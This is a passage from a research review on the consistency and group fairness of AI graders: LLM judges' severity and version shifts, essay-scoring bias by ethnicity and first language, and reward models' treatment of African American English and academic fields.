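θ is again quality, and bₖ is the quality at which a judge has an even chance of giving a score of at least k. Discrimination, a, is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality. An edit that raises every bₖ makes the judge harsher, and one that lowers a makes it separate good work from bad less clearly. The study fitted separate values for an original prompt and for versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. None of the seven judges met the study's standards for both reliability and consistency across prompts on all 20 criteria. Because the judges used different parts of the rating scales, the study compared estimates of quality instead of a and b, so its results don't show whether the edits mainly changed severity or discrimination.

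### Different graders

In the essay audit, Llama 3.3 70B scored ENEM essays an average of 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Yet all 12 judges' scores had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a school that used it to choose a judge wouldn't discover that one would fail far more students than another. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays and may be too generous or too harsh, but that wouldn't change the 219-point gap between the judges.

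On the English essays, the two trained human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest of the 11 judges' averages was 15% to 33%. This exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of 11 judges tend to be further apart than two people. The audit therefore also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the human raters.

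The ENEM marks would also be more reliable if one judge marked every essay. Differences between essays accounted for 60% of the variance, and differences in the judges' severity for 17%. Another 15% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays or essay topics, and the rest from variation between repeated runs. Reliability would be 0.60 if a randomly chosen judge marked each essay once, and about 0.72 if a single judge marked them all, because severity would then be the same for every essay. Mixing judges at random therefore adds random error, which flattens the regression slopes for every group.

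A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 judges compressed the scale, so their marks fell further below the human marks as the essays got better. Another set showed no such pattern, and on a set of long narratives the median judge did the reverse. The audit sorted essays by one human rater's marks and measured the gap against the other's, so regression to the mean can't explain the compression. When a judge compresses the scale, a one-point difference in its scores reflects more than one point of quality, so the line that predicts human marks from its scores is steeper. Compression also makes a judge seem generous to a group with many weak writers.

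The audit found no evidence that severity distorts the choice of the best judge. It ranked judges by their agreement with the human marks, then removed each judge's average severity and ranked them again. The largest reversal between two judges was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. Smaller distortions may exist, since the test could only detect reversals of about 0.11 or more. The audit also failed to confirm that judges reach human accuracy. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between the two trained raters on only one of the four English sets. (Its comparison of halo effects, described earlier, was inconclusive.)

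Judges' rankings change with the kind of task. In Norman and colleagues' audit, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. They ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. On MT-Bench the kappas ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511, so small differences could move a judge several places.

They also warn that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance agreement can't be the whole explanation, because with the chance rate of one third that they assume, agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. Their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa presumably includes them.

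In Sachdeva and Boudol's analysis of hate speech ratings, all nine language models were readier than the median person to rate comments as hateful. The models also differed from one another. The odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times those for GPT-5.4.

The models' severity varied by question, which a single overall figure doesn't show. Relative to their overall severity, the models were more likely to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment told an immigrant to learn the language, and about 65% of people considered it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. On the three most extreme questions, the models didn't use the five answers in a consistent order from mild to severe. They still agreed fairly well with one another about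 violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), so high agreement didn't guarantee that the scale worked.

### New versions of the same grader

Providers update their models, and users may treat the new version as the same grader. The essay audit compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the ENEM essays.

| Change | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
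| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they had no common direction, even within the Claude Sonnet family. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, it would see a false decline of 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks. The shifts may partly reflect changes in how Amazon's service runs the models, since they were accessed through that service and couldn't be examined directly. The provider also withdrew the audit's access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so only 11 judges marked the English essays.

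Updating a grader can make it appear biased between groups. Suppose Sonnet 4.6 marks 70% of learners' essays and 30% of native speakers' essays, while Sonnet 4.5 marks the rest. If the essays are equally good, the learners' average will be 53 points lower, although neither version treats the groups differently. An auditor can avoid this error by recording which version produced each score and including the version in the regression.

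In four of the five pairs, the update changed agreement with human marks as well as severity, contrary to the audit's prediction that agreement would stay the same. Someone monitoring agreement might therefore notice that something had changed, but could not tell from it whether the grader had become harsher or more lenient.

Yang and colleagues found no reliable change in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax's models, from M2 to M2.7. This doesn't contradict the essay audit, because in most of their tests judges chose between two answers, and a change in severity that affects both answers equally doesn't change the choice.

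### Why repetition doesn't remove bias

Averaging several runs makes a score steadier but doesn't remove its bias, as was also true of language models' estimates of a group's views. Sonnet 4.6 scores ENEM essays an average of 189 points below the human marks, and the typical standard deviation between runs in the audit was about 43. These two figures alone would give a typical error of 194 points for one run and 189 for the average of a hundred. Sonnet's actual error with three runs was larger, at 243, because the gap between its scores and the human marks also varied from essay to essay, which more runs don't fix.

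Averaging different judges helps more, since some of their individual errors cancel out. But the average of all 12 judges would still be 88 points below the human marks, because 11 of them gave lower marks than the human raters.

Taking a majority vote also helps little when a judge's errors are correlated. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five votes will be right 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues estimated correlations between the errors of repeated votes on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen's. With a correlation of 0.7, their formula gives the majority of five an accuracy of only 81%. The smallest Qwen judge's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, but because it was wrong more often than right, independent votes wouldn't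 have helped it either. Their predictions of jury accuracy on LLMBar are stronger evidence that correlation matters. The predictions were off by about 8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, but by less than 1 point when they allowed for correlation.

Experiments with averaging fit this account. The four runs on handwritten exams had average errors of 1.88 to 2.01 points, and averaging their scores gave an error of 1.87. This grader was already accurate, so averaging could improve it only a little. Averaging several runs of the less stable GPT model that marked coursework sometimes gave worse results than any single run.

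Highly reliable graders can still be completely invalid. In the item-response study, AI judges of generated images had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with people's. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a judge's consistency under harmless edits puts no lower or upper limit on how often it notices changes that matter. They therefore see no reason to expect that combining several verdicts will make judges notice more of these changes.

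### Is inconsistency greater for some groups?

Most of these studies can't show whether automated graders work equally well for different groups of people. The essay audit had no information about the writers' backgrounds. Norman et al., Yang et al., and the item-response study compared judges and tasks, not groups of people.

Noisier scores flatten a group's regression line, which can hurt its best members. If the variance of a single judge's errors on the ENEM essays were twice as large for learners as for native speakers, reliability for the learners would fall from 0.72 to about 0.57, and their regression line would be about a fifth flatter.

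Some studies of hate speech do compare groups, in this case the people a text is about. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term β to the Rasch model for each combination of nine language models and 14 target groups:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ − β

A positive β means the model has a higher threshold for rating comments about that group as hateful. Of the 126 terms, 82 differed significantly from zero, far more than chance would produce. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The more capable models tended to flag comments about Black people less readily, while the less capable ones tended to flag them more readily.

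These terms compare the models with human raters, so they could also reflect the raters' biases. They could arise without any bias if a model compresses the scale and comments about one group are more hateful on average, because the Rasch model assumes equal responsiveness. The terms measure severity towards each group and don't show whether a model's ratings vary more from run to run for some groups, since each model rated each comment only once.

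Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, came closer to measuring whether graders are more inconsistent for some groups than for others. They ran seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences about 125 groups. Hate scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.194 for sentences about sexual orientation and 0.311 for sentences about people's education or interests. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, because scores averaged 0.822 in the first category and 0.500 in the second, which left less room for variation in the first. The standard deviations also mix disagreement between systems with differences between sentences. For identical sentences about "woke people", the systems' average scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.943.

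Changing only the group named in a sentence avoids that mixture. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) put seven groups into the same 325 hateful sentence templates and had four language models classify the resulting sentences. Depending on the model, the verdict changed with the group in 0.9% to 10.5% of templates. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. All four models had at least 95% balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts.

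The models' explanations suggest a reason. For 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed hate against women, it described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same words were about another group. The same wording may not always mean the same thing, since "Women like you" may more naturally address one person than "Muslims like you" does. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is not ambiguous in this way.

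Nobody appears to have combined this design with repeated runs, which would distinguish a steady difference between groups from a difference in noise. Running the models would cost little, since the essay audit's 110,571 calls cost about $460.

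## Do automated essay graders treat all student groups alike?

The most direct evidence on whether automated graders treat groups alike comes from essay scoring. Trained raters have marked large collections of essays, and some of these collections also record each writer's ethnicity, gender or first language, which few other datasets do. Researchers can run a new grader on the same essays and compare its scores with the human marks for each group.

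Most of the evidence in this section comes from two essay collections. PERSUADE contains more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, which raters marked from 1 to 6. TOEFL11 contains 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays from each of eleven first languages. Human marks can be unfair too, so these collections show only whether a grader treats groups differently than human raters do. Texas already uses a mix of automated and human scoring on its state test, and the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the results were accurate, reliable and fair.

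### The standardized mean difference

Testing companies usually check a grader's fairness with the standardized mean difference, or SMD. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, describe the version that ETS uses for groups. It first converts the grader's scores and the human marks to standard deviations above or below their own averages. The group's SMD is then

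SMD = average of (standardized grader score − standardized human mark)

over the essays in that group. A value beyond 0.1 in either direction calls for further checks. Another version, which Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) give in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, subtracts the average human mark from the average grader score and divides by the standard deviation of the human marks. Testing companies commonly want this overall figure to be below 0.15. If a grader takes a point off every essay, the second version registers it and the first doesn't.

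The SMD can flag a grader that has no bias. Loukina and colleagues simulated such a grader for a speaking test by adding random noise to the human marks, without using the test-takers' first languages. Its scores correlated with the marks at 0.83, but its SMD was still −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, both outside the limit.

The cause is the groups' different averages. If a grader's scores are the human marks plus noise, a group's SMD is

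SMD = −(1 − r) × z

where r is the correlation between scores and marks, and z is the group's average human mark in standard deviations from the overall average. German speakers averaged about 0.78 above it, which gives −0.17 × 0.78 = −0.13. Japanese speakers averaged about 0.63 below it, which gives +0.11. When Loukina and colleagues drew samples in which all the language groups had the same distribution of human marks, the SMDs fell below 0.02.

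Comparing raw averages can also miss an unfair grader. Loukina and colleagues built one that scored spoken answers using only the speaker's home country and the country where they took the test. It gave people roughly the average mark for their country, so its errors averaged out within each language group, and first language explained only 0.2% of the variation in them. Among people with the same human mark, however, first language explained a further 20.7%. The standardized mean difference did detect the unfairness, with values of +0.93 for German speakers and −0.70 for Japanese speakers, because standardizing stretched the grader's narrow range of scores.

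Regressing the grader's error on the human mark and the group avoids both mistakes because it compares students with the same human mark. It can also reveal a difference in slope, which the SMD misses if the grader overmarks a group's weak essays and undermarks its strong ones by the same amount. But this regression runs in the opposite direction to Cleary's, so random error in the human marks can make a fair grader look harsh on a group with lower marks.

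Standard advice still includes checking a grader's average error. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, propose comparing a grader's accuracy and average signed error across groups, and treat an average error near zero as a sign of fairness. The grader that used only countries would do well on average error.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

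*Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) is an early study of essay scoring by a modern language model. The two ETS researchers had GPT-4o score 13,121 PERSUADE essays with the same scoring guide the human raters used. They gave it no scored examples, which is what "zero-shot" means, and didn't tell it the students' ethnicity.

The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, published the main figures from a June 2024 draft. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, about 0.9 points lower than the human raters' average of 3.7. The gap was also about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students, but about 1.1 for Asian American students, who averaged 4.3 from the human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o. Asian American students still had the highest average under GPT-4o. Johnson and Zhang said the extra penalty "doesn't seem fair" and was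 too large to ignore, though not very large.

General harshness doesn't explain the extra penalty, because a fixed deduction affects everyone equally. Compression might. Suppose GPT-4o adds only two thirds of a point for each extra point of quality, whoever wrote the essay:

GPT-4o score = 2.8 + 0.67 × (human mark − 3.7)

A group that averages 4.3 would then get 2.8 + 0.67 × 0.6 = 3.2, the average that Asian American students received. So a grader with no bias against any group could produce exactly the reported averages.

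GPT-4o seems to compress the top of the scale. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6. It also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that human raters marked 5. Under the formula above, an essay that deserves a 6 gets about 4.3 on average, so 6s would be rare.

The other groups fit this explanation slightly less well. Compression should also have made GPT-4o score groups with lower averages less harshly. Across PERSUADE, Black and Hispanic students average about 0.3 points less than white students, so the gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores should be about 0.1 points smaller for them. The reported gaps were about the same for all three groups, but rounding could hide a difference of 0.1.

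Comparing students with the same human mark would separate compression from a penalty specific to Asian American students. If GPT-4o still gave their essays lower scores than other students' essays with the same mark, compression couldn't be the reason. This test would be demanding because random error in the human marks makes a fair grader look slightly generous to a high-scoring group. Johnson and Zhang calculated differences adjusted for the randomness of the human marks, but the averages above are unadjusted, which matters little for groups this large.

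Earlier graders sometimes erred in the opposite direction. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that ETS's e-rater gave inflated TOEFL scores to students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some of them may have memorised well-organised paragraphs that human raters recognised as off-topic. A grader from a 2021 competition also scored Asian Americans' answers on a reading test higher than human raters did. Bias for or against Asian students evidently varies from one grader to the next.

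GPT-4o's harshness is less unusual. *Differences between human and AI scoring* (2026), a meta-analysis of English tests, found that purpose-built engines differed little from human raters, while language models differed by more than a standard deviation. The Hechinger Report suggests that showing the model a few marked essays might help. But in The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, ChatGPT saw a sample essay for each mark and the percentage of essays that had received it, and still used a different range of marks from the human raters.

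### What remains when human marks are equal

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, compared students with equal human marks. They trained XLNet, an older language model, on part of PERSUADE and tested it on 10,356 other essays. They then weighted the essays so that the two groups in each comparison had the same distribution of human marks. XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys with the same marks, and Black students 0.07 lower than white students with the same marks. No other overall difference was statistically significant, nor was any difference within a single essay topic.

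Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet slightly magnified the gaps in the human marks. But a fair grader would appear to do the same, because random error in the human marks creates a gap of (1 − ρ) times the difference between the groups' average marks, where ρ is the marks' reliability. Agreement between two PERSUADE raters was 0.745. If the final mark has the same reliability, 1 − ρ is about 0.26. If it is as reliable as an average of two raters, 1 − ρ is about 0.15. The last column of the table uses this range and assumes a standard deviation of about one point.

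| Comparison | Gap in average human marks | XLNet's gap at equal marks | Gap expected from a fair grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls minus boys | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Black minus white | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.04 to −0.08 |
| Hispanic minus white | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.05 to −0.09 |
| Asian minus white | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| English learners minus others | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.10 to −0.17 |
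| Poorer students minus others | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.10 to −0.17 |
| Disabled students minus others | −0.61 | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.16 |

Only the Asian–white gap clearly differs from what rating noise would produce, and it wasn't statistically significant. The calculation is rough, partly because the average marks come from the whole collection while XLNet's gaps come from the test essays. Even so, the two significant gaps are weak evidence that XLNet added bias of its own. The human marks may still contain bias that XLNet learned.

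### Eleven first languages on the TOEFL

The largest study comparing students by first language is Gayed (2026), *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 480 TOEFL essays about two topics, then used it to grade all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, which cover eight other topics.

At least two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5, but TOEFL11 includes only a band: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The grader put 77.8% of essays in the same band as the raters, and its accuracy hardly varied between topics. Gayed compared the grader's scores for essays in the same band. The table gives each group's offset in within-band standard deviations. A positive offset means the grader scored the group's essays above the band's average.

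| First language | Essays that raters put in the high band | Grader's offset | High-band essays that the grader also put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 85.6% |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 79.8% |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 79.3% |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 75.1% |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 | 74.4% |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 | 68.6% |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 | 70.6% |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 57.5% |
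| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 57.7% |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 | 59.3% |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 51.6% |

Gayed emphasises the difference between regions. The grader gave speakers of the four European languages higher scores than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, by 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. The effect on accuracy depended on the band. In the low band, the grader matched the raters on 66.0% of East Asian essays but only 48.3% of European ones, and it moved most of the rest of the European essays up to medium. In the high band, it moved East Asian essays down more often than European ones.

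The makeup of the training data doesn't seem to explain the differences in offset. The 480 training essays included similar numbers by Korean speakers (56) and Spanish speakers (52), but the Korean speakers' offset was −0.34 and the Spanish speakers' was +0.11. Chinese speakers wrote the most training essays, 83, and also had a negative offset.

Gayed leaves two explanations open. The grader may penalise features of writing associated with some languages, or the broad bands may hide real differences in quality. The table partly supports the second, because the offsets follow each group's overall level more closely than its region. Hindi speakers did well with both the raters and the grader, while Italian speakers had a middling share of high-band essays and an offset near zero. Across the eleven languages, the correlation between the share of high-band essays and the offset is 0.94. A group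 with many strong writers will probably have more essays near the top of each band, and a fair grader would score those essays higher.

The size of the gaps suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. If marks are normally distributed within each group, European and East Asian, and the raters' average mark has a reliability of 0.8, we can estimate the gaps a fair grader would produce. Given the share of essays in each band, they would be about 0.11 points in the low band, 0.17 in the medium band and 0.25 in the high band. That is about half of the observed gap in the low and medium bands, and most of it in the high band. If the grader compresses the scale, real differences would account for less of the gaps.

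Another grader erred in a similar way. Gayed describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, which tested a version of GPT-3.5 trained on TOEFL11 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model gave all four groups higher scores than the human raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers (SMD +0.29). This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to Gemma, but both studies used TOEFL11, so the same hidden differences within score bands could affect both. Checking the raters' original marks, or having people rate a sample of the essays again, would settle much of the question of whether they do.

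### Does GPT-4o recognise non-native writers?

A grader might penalise a group because it can tell which essays that group wrote. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025, *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*) asked GPT-4o to guess whether the writers of 5,592 PERSUADE essays were native English speakers. In a separate session, GPT-4o marked the essays using a scoring guide and three marked examples.

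GPT-4o gave a definite answer about whether the writer was a native English speaker for about 99% of essays, and it was right about 82% of the time on average. Because 90% of the writers were native speakers, answering "native" every time would have been more accurate on five of the six topics. The exception was distance learning, where GPT-4o was right 86% of the time and a quarter of the writers were non-native. Kwako and Ormerod found a similar pattern in XLNet, whose internal features identified English learners well on distance learning, with a kappa of 0.75, but reached no more than 0.33 on any other topic. GPT-4o rarely guessed a writer's gender, and its marks showed little sign of gender bias.

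Yang, Raković and colleagues report that the marks were more biased when GPT-4o had correctly predicted the writer's background. The next table gives the gaps implied by their regressions. Each gap is the average error for non-native writers minus that for native writers.

| Topic | Non-native writers | Gap when GPT-4o guessed correctly | Gap when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 26 of 875 | −0.21 | −0.55 |
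| Compulsory activities | 60 of 839 | −0.19 | +0.30 |
| Phones at school | 32 of 813 | +0.37 | −0.29 |
| Grades required for activities | 37 of 807 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Community service | 32 of 760 | +0.23 | −0.39 |
| Distance learning | 374 of 1,498 | +0.24 | −0.48 |
| All topics together | 561 of 5,592 | +0.42 | −0.08 |

Among writers whose language background GPT-4o identified correctly, the gap between native and non-native writers was larger for all topics combined than for any single topic. This happened because two thirds of the non-native writers, but 22% of the native writers, wrote about distance learning, a topic on which GPT-4o made larger errors for both groups. For the correctly identified native writers, the average error was 0.69 on that topic and between −0.19 and 0.57 on the others. The combined gap therefore partly reflects differences in topic. An uneven spread of topics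 might also contribute to the gap for Asian American students in Johnson and Zhang's averages.

The gap persists within topics, however. Among essays on distance learning with the same human mark, first language explained 9.3% of the variation in GPT-4o's errors when the model had correctly guessed the writer's language background, and 5.1% when it hadn't. The paper doesn't specify whether a positive error means the mark was too high or too low, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o was harsh or generous to the non-native writers it recognised.

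The results also don't show that recognising a writer as native or non-native changes the mark. GPT-4o probably identifies non-native writers most easily when their English has many mistakes, and it probably misclassifies native writers as non-native when they write poorly. The writers it classifies correctly would then tend to be weak non-native writers and strong native ones. A grader that compresses the scale would make different errors for those two groups even without any information about the writers. A better experiment would keep the essay the same and vary only whether GPT-4o is told that the writer is native or non-native. Yang, Raković and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which GPT-4's bias didn't vary significantly with gender or first language.

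### An older engine and language models for English learners

Replacing an older grader with a language model doesn't necessarily make scoring fairer. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared PEG, a commercial engine that uses more than 800 text features, with three language models. The graders marked 541 essays by American third and fourth graders, many of whom were still learning English. Professional raters had given each essay 6 to 30 points in total. The language models had five marked examples and a description of the age group.

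The table gives each grader's agreement with the human marks as a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last two columns show the difference in the typical size of its errors and the share of the variation in errors that English-learner status explained after accounting for the human mark.

| Grader | Agreement, other students | Agreement, English learners | Extra error for English learners (points) | Explained at equal marks |
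|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 | +0.69 (significant) | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.21 | 1.0% (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 | −0.35 | 1.6% (significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.9% (significant) |

PEG's errors were larger for English learners overall, but the difference wasn't significant among essays with the same human mark. Its errors were presumably larger at the marks English learners tended to get. The language models showed no significant difference in error size overall but a small one among essays with the same mark. Huang and Wilson conclude that the language models reduced the obvious disparities but left subtler ones.

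PEG and Gemini differ less than the significance tests suggest. At equal marks, the figures are 0.6% for PEG and 0.9% for Gemini, a gap too small to show that one treats English learners more fairly than the other. These percentages also don't show whether a grader was too harsh or too lenient. As with XLNet, even a fair grader could show a small difference between groups at equal marks because of random error in the human marks.

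PEG also had the largest gap in agreement between the two groups, yet it agreed with the human marks on English learners' essays slightly better than any of the language models did. A school that chose the grader with the smallest gap would therefore not be choosing the most accurate one for English learners. (Whether different training data would help these students is a question about correcting graders, which comes later.)

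### Which findings hold at equal human marks?

| Finding | At equal human marks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o marks Asian American students down by an extra 0.2 points (Johnson and Zhang) | The reported averages are a raw gap, which compression could explain. |
| XLNet favours girls over boys and white over Black students (Kwako and Ormerod) | Holds, but is no larger than random error in the marks could produce. |
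| Gemma scores European writers above East Asian ones (Gayed) | Holds within broad bands. Real differences in quality could explain roughly half of it or more. |
| GPT-4o's errors differ for non-native writers (Yang, Raković and colleagues) | Holds, including on the topic with the most non-native writers, but the direction is unclear. |
| PEG makes larger errors for English learners (Huang and Wilson) | Not significant. |
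| Three language models treat English learners differently (Huang and Wilson) | Holds, but is small and has no reported direction. |

The TOEFL result is the strongest evidence here that a grader treats groups differently, because the gap has a clear direction, appears in all three bands and seems too large for hidden differences in quality alone to explain. But the table's comparisons at equal marks all depend on the human marks, or the bands based on them, being accurate. Errors-in-variables regression could correct for random error in the marks if PERSUADE included the two raters' separate marks for each essay, but it includes only the final mark.

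## Do reward models predict preferences equally well for all users?

Auditing reward models by group is harder than auditing essay graders, because few datasets record who chose which answer. In PRISM, one of the exceptions, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers and described themselves in a survey. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of them two years later to test personalised chatbots. Most audits have instead rewritten existing answers in a dialect, compared rewards with opinion polls, or simulated the users.

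### Answers converted into a dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, their name for African American English. They started from RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2. Each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and a reward model gets the item right if it gives the preferred answer the higher reward. They removed programming questions, leaving 1,843 items, and used software to convert all three texts in each item into the dialect. Ten of the software's rules change grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and another ten respell words to match their pronunciation.

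All 17 models were less accurate on the converted items. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. The drop was significant for 12 models, and the largest was 7 percentage points. On the question about the partner's PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in the dialect it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

This comparison measures differential validity, because it shows how often the rewards match the criterion in each dialect. But nobody chose between the converted answers. Mire and colleagues assumed that the original labels still applied, and some of those labels were never human choices, since RewardBench sometimes counts a stronger model's answer as the better one. If conversion made the rejected answer better in some items, even a good reward model would lose accuracy. For a model that is right 78% of the time, this would have to happen in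 about 7% of items to explain a 4-point loss. That seems too many for rules meant to keep the content, so wrong labels probably don't account for the whole loss.

The quality of the conversion is a more serious problem. Students who speak the dialect rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. Human raters might also choose less consistently between two awkward texts. If so, some of the lost accuracy comes from the software and would not occur with answers that speakers wrote themselves.

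Mire and colleagues also compared the rewards for the same text in standard English and in the dialect, using 2,365 pairs written by people as well as the converted answers. As a further check, they used a classifier to estimate how strongly each text resembles the dialect, and correlated that estimate with the reward. The table shows how many results were significant.

| Test | Models favouring standard English | Models favouring the dialect | No significant difference |
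|---|---|---|---|
| Paired texts, converted by software | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Paired texts, written by people | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Correlation with dialect strength, converted texts | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Correlation with dialect strength, texts written by people | 9 | 8 | 0 |

On the converted pairs, effect sizes ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations in favour of standard English. On the human-written pairs, they ranged from 0.34 in favour of standard English to 0.65 in favour of the dialect. The paired comparison is the better test because both versions have the same content, whereas the correlation compares texts about different things. Still, the two tests agree in direction for 12 of the 15 models with a significant preference on the human-written pairs. The direction of the preference therefore seems to depend on the model.

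Reward models may also give rewritten text lower scores, regardless of dialect. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of models that score images, found that a scorer penalised any change to the original pixels, which an auditor could mistake for a preference about skin tone. The standard English version was the original in the converted pairs, but in most of the human-written pairs, a person had translated the dialect original into standard English. A penalty for rewriting would push results towards standard English in the converted pairs and towards the dialect in the human-written pairs, which is roughly what happened. But the human-written texts are weak evidence either way, because they were mostly tweets and the reward models scored them without a prompt, which is not how people normally use these models.

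In a last test, the prompt was in the dialect and the answer was in either the dialect or standard English. All 17 models gave higher rewards to the standard English answers. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards standard English, but whether this is a bias depends on what users want. They cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. If most speakers feel that way, the higher rewards predict their preferences correctly. These comparisons measure only the mean gap in rewards. A test for predictive bias would require asking speakers to choose between the two versions and then estimating the dialect term in the pairwise regression.

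### Equal average rewards for eight academic fields

Different groups also ask chatbots different questions. To allow for this in their audit, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, used academic fields as the groups. They collected 2,000 abstracts from each of eight fields on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the answer was the real abstract. Because experts had written all the abstracts, Song and colleagues assumed that the abstracts were equally good across fields and that a fair reward model would give every field the same average reward.

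For each of the eight reward models, average rewards differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. But nobody rated the abstracts, so the study can't show whether these gaps match differences in quality. For example, mathematicians often write abstracts of only a sentence or two, which may be worse answers to the prompt. The average rewards from five of the other seven models had correlations above 0.8 with those from Nvidia's Nemotron. The models might share a bias, or they might all be responding to real differences between the abstracts.

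Even if the abstracts were equally good, different average rewards wouldn't show that the rewards were less valid for some fields, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how a model ranks those answers.

The study's main measure is also flawed because it depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. Song and colleagues divide the largest gap between two fields by the model's average reward, to allow for models that use different scales. Suppose two fields have average rewards of 1 and 2, so the gap is 67% of the overall average of 1.5. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the model's predictions, but it reduces the figure to 9%. Subtracting 2 from every original reward changes the figure to −200%.

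The study also reports F-statistics, which compare the differences between fields with the variation within them. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect an F-statistic. The last column of the table converts each F-statistic into the share of the variation in rewards that the field explains.

| Reward model | Largest gap divided by average reward | F-statistic | Variation explained by field |
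|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 9.8% | 70 | 3% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 12.5% | 428 | 16% |
| Eurus 7B | 39.5% | 156 | 6% |
| GRM Llama 3 8B | 82.1% | 135 | 6% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 87.5% | 518 | 18% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 110.6% | 270 | 11% |
| FsfairX | −111.5% | 233 | 9% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | 262.9% | 385 | 14% |

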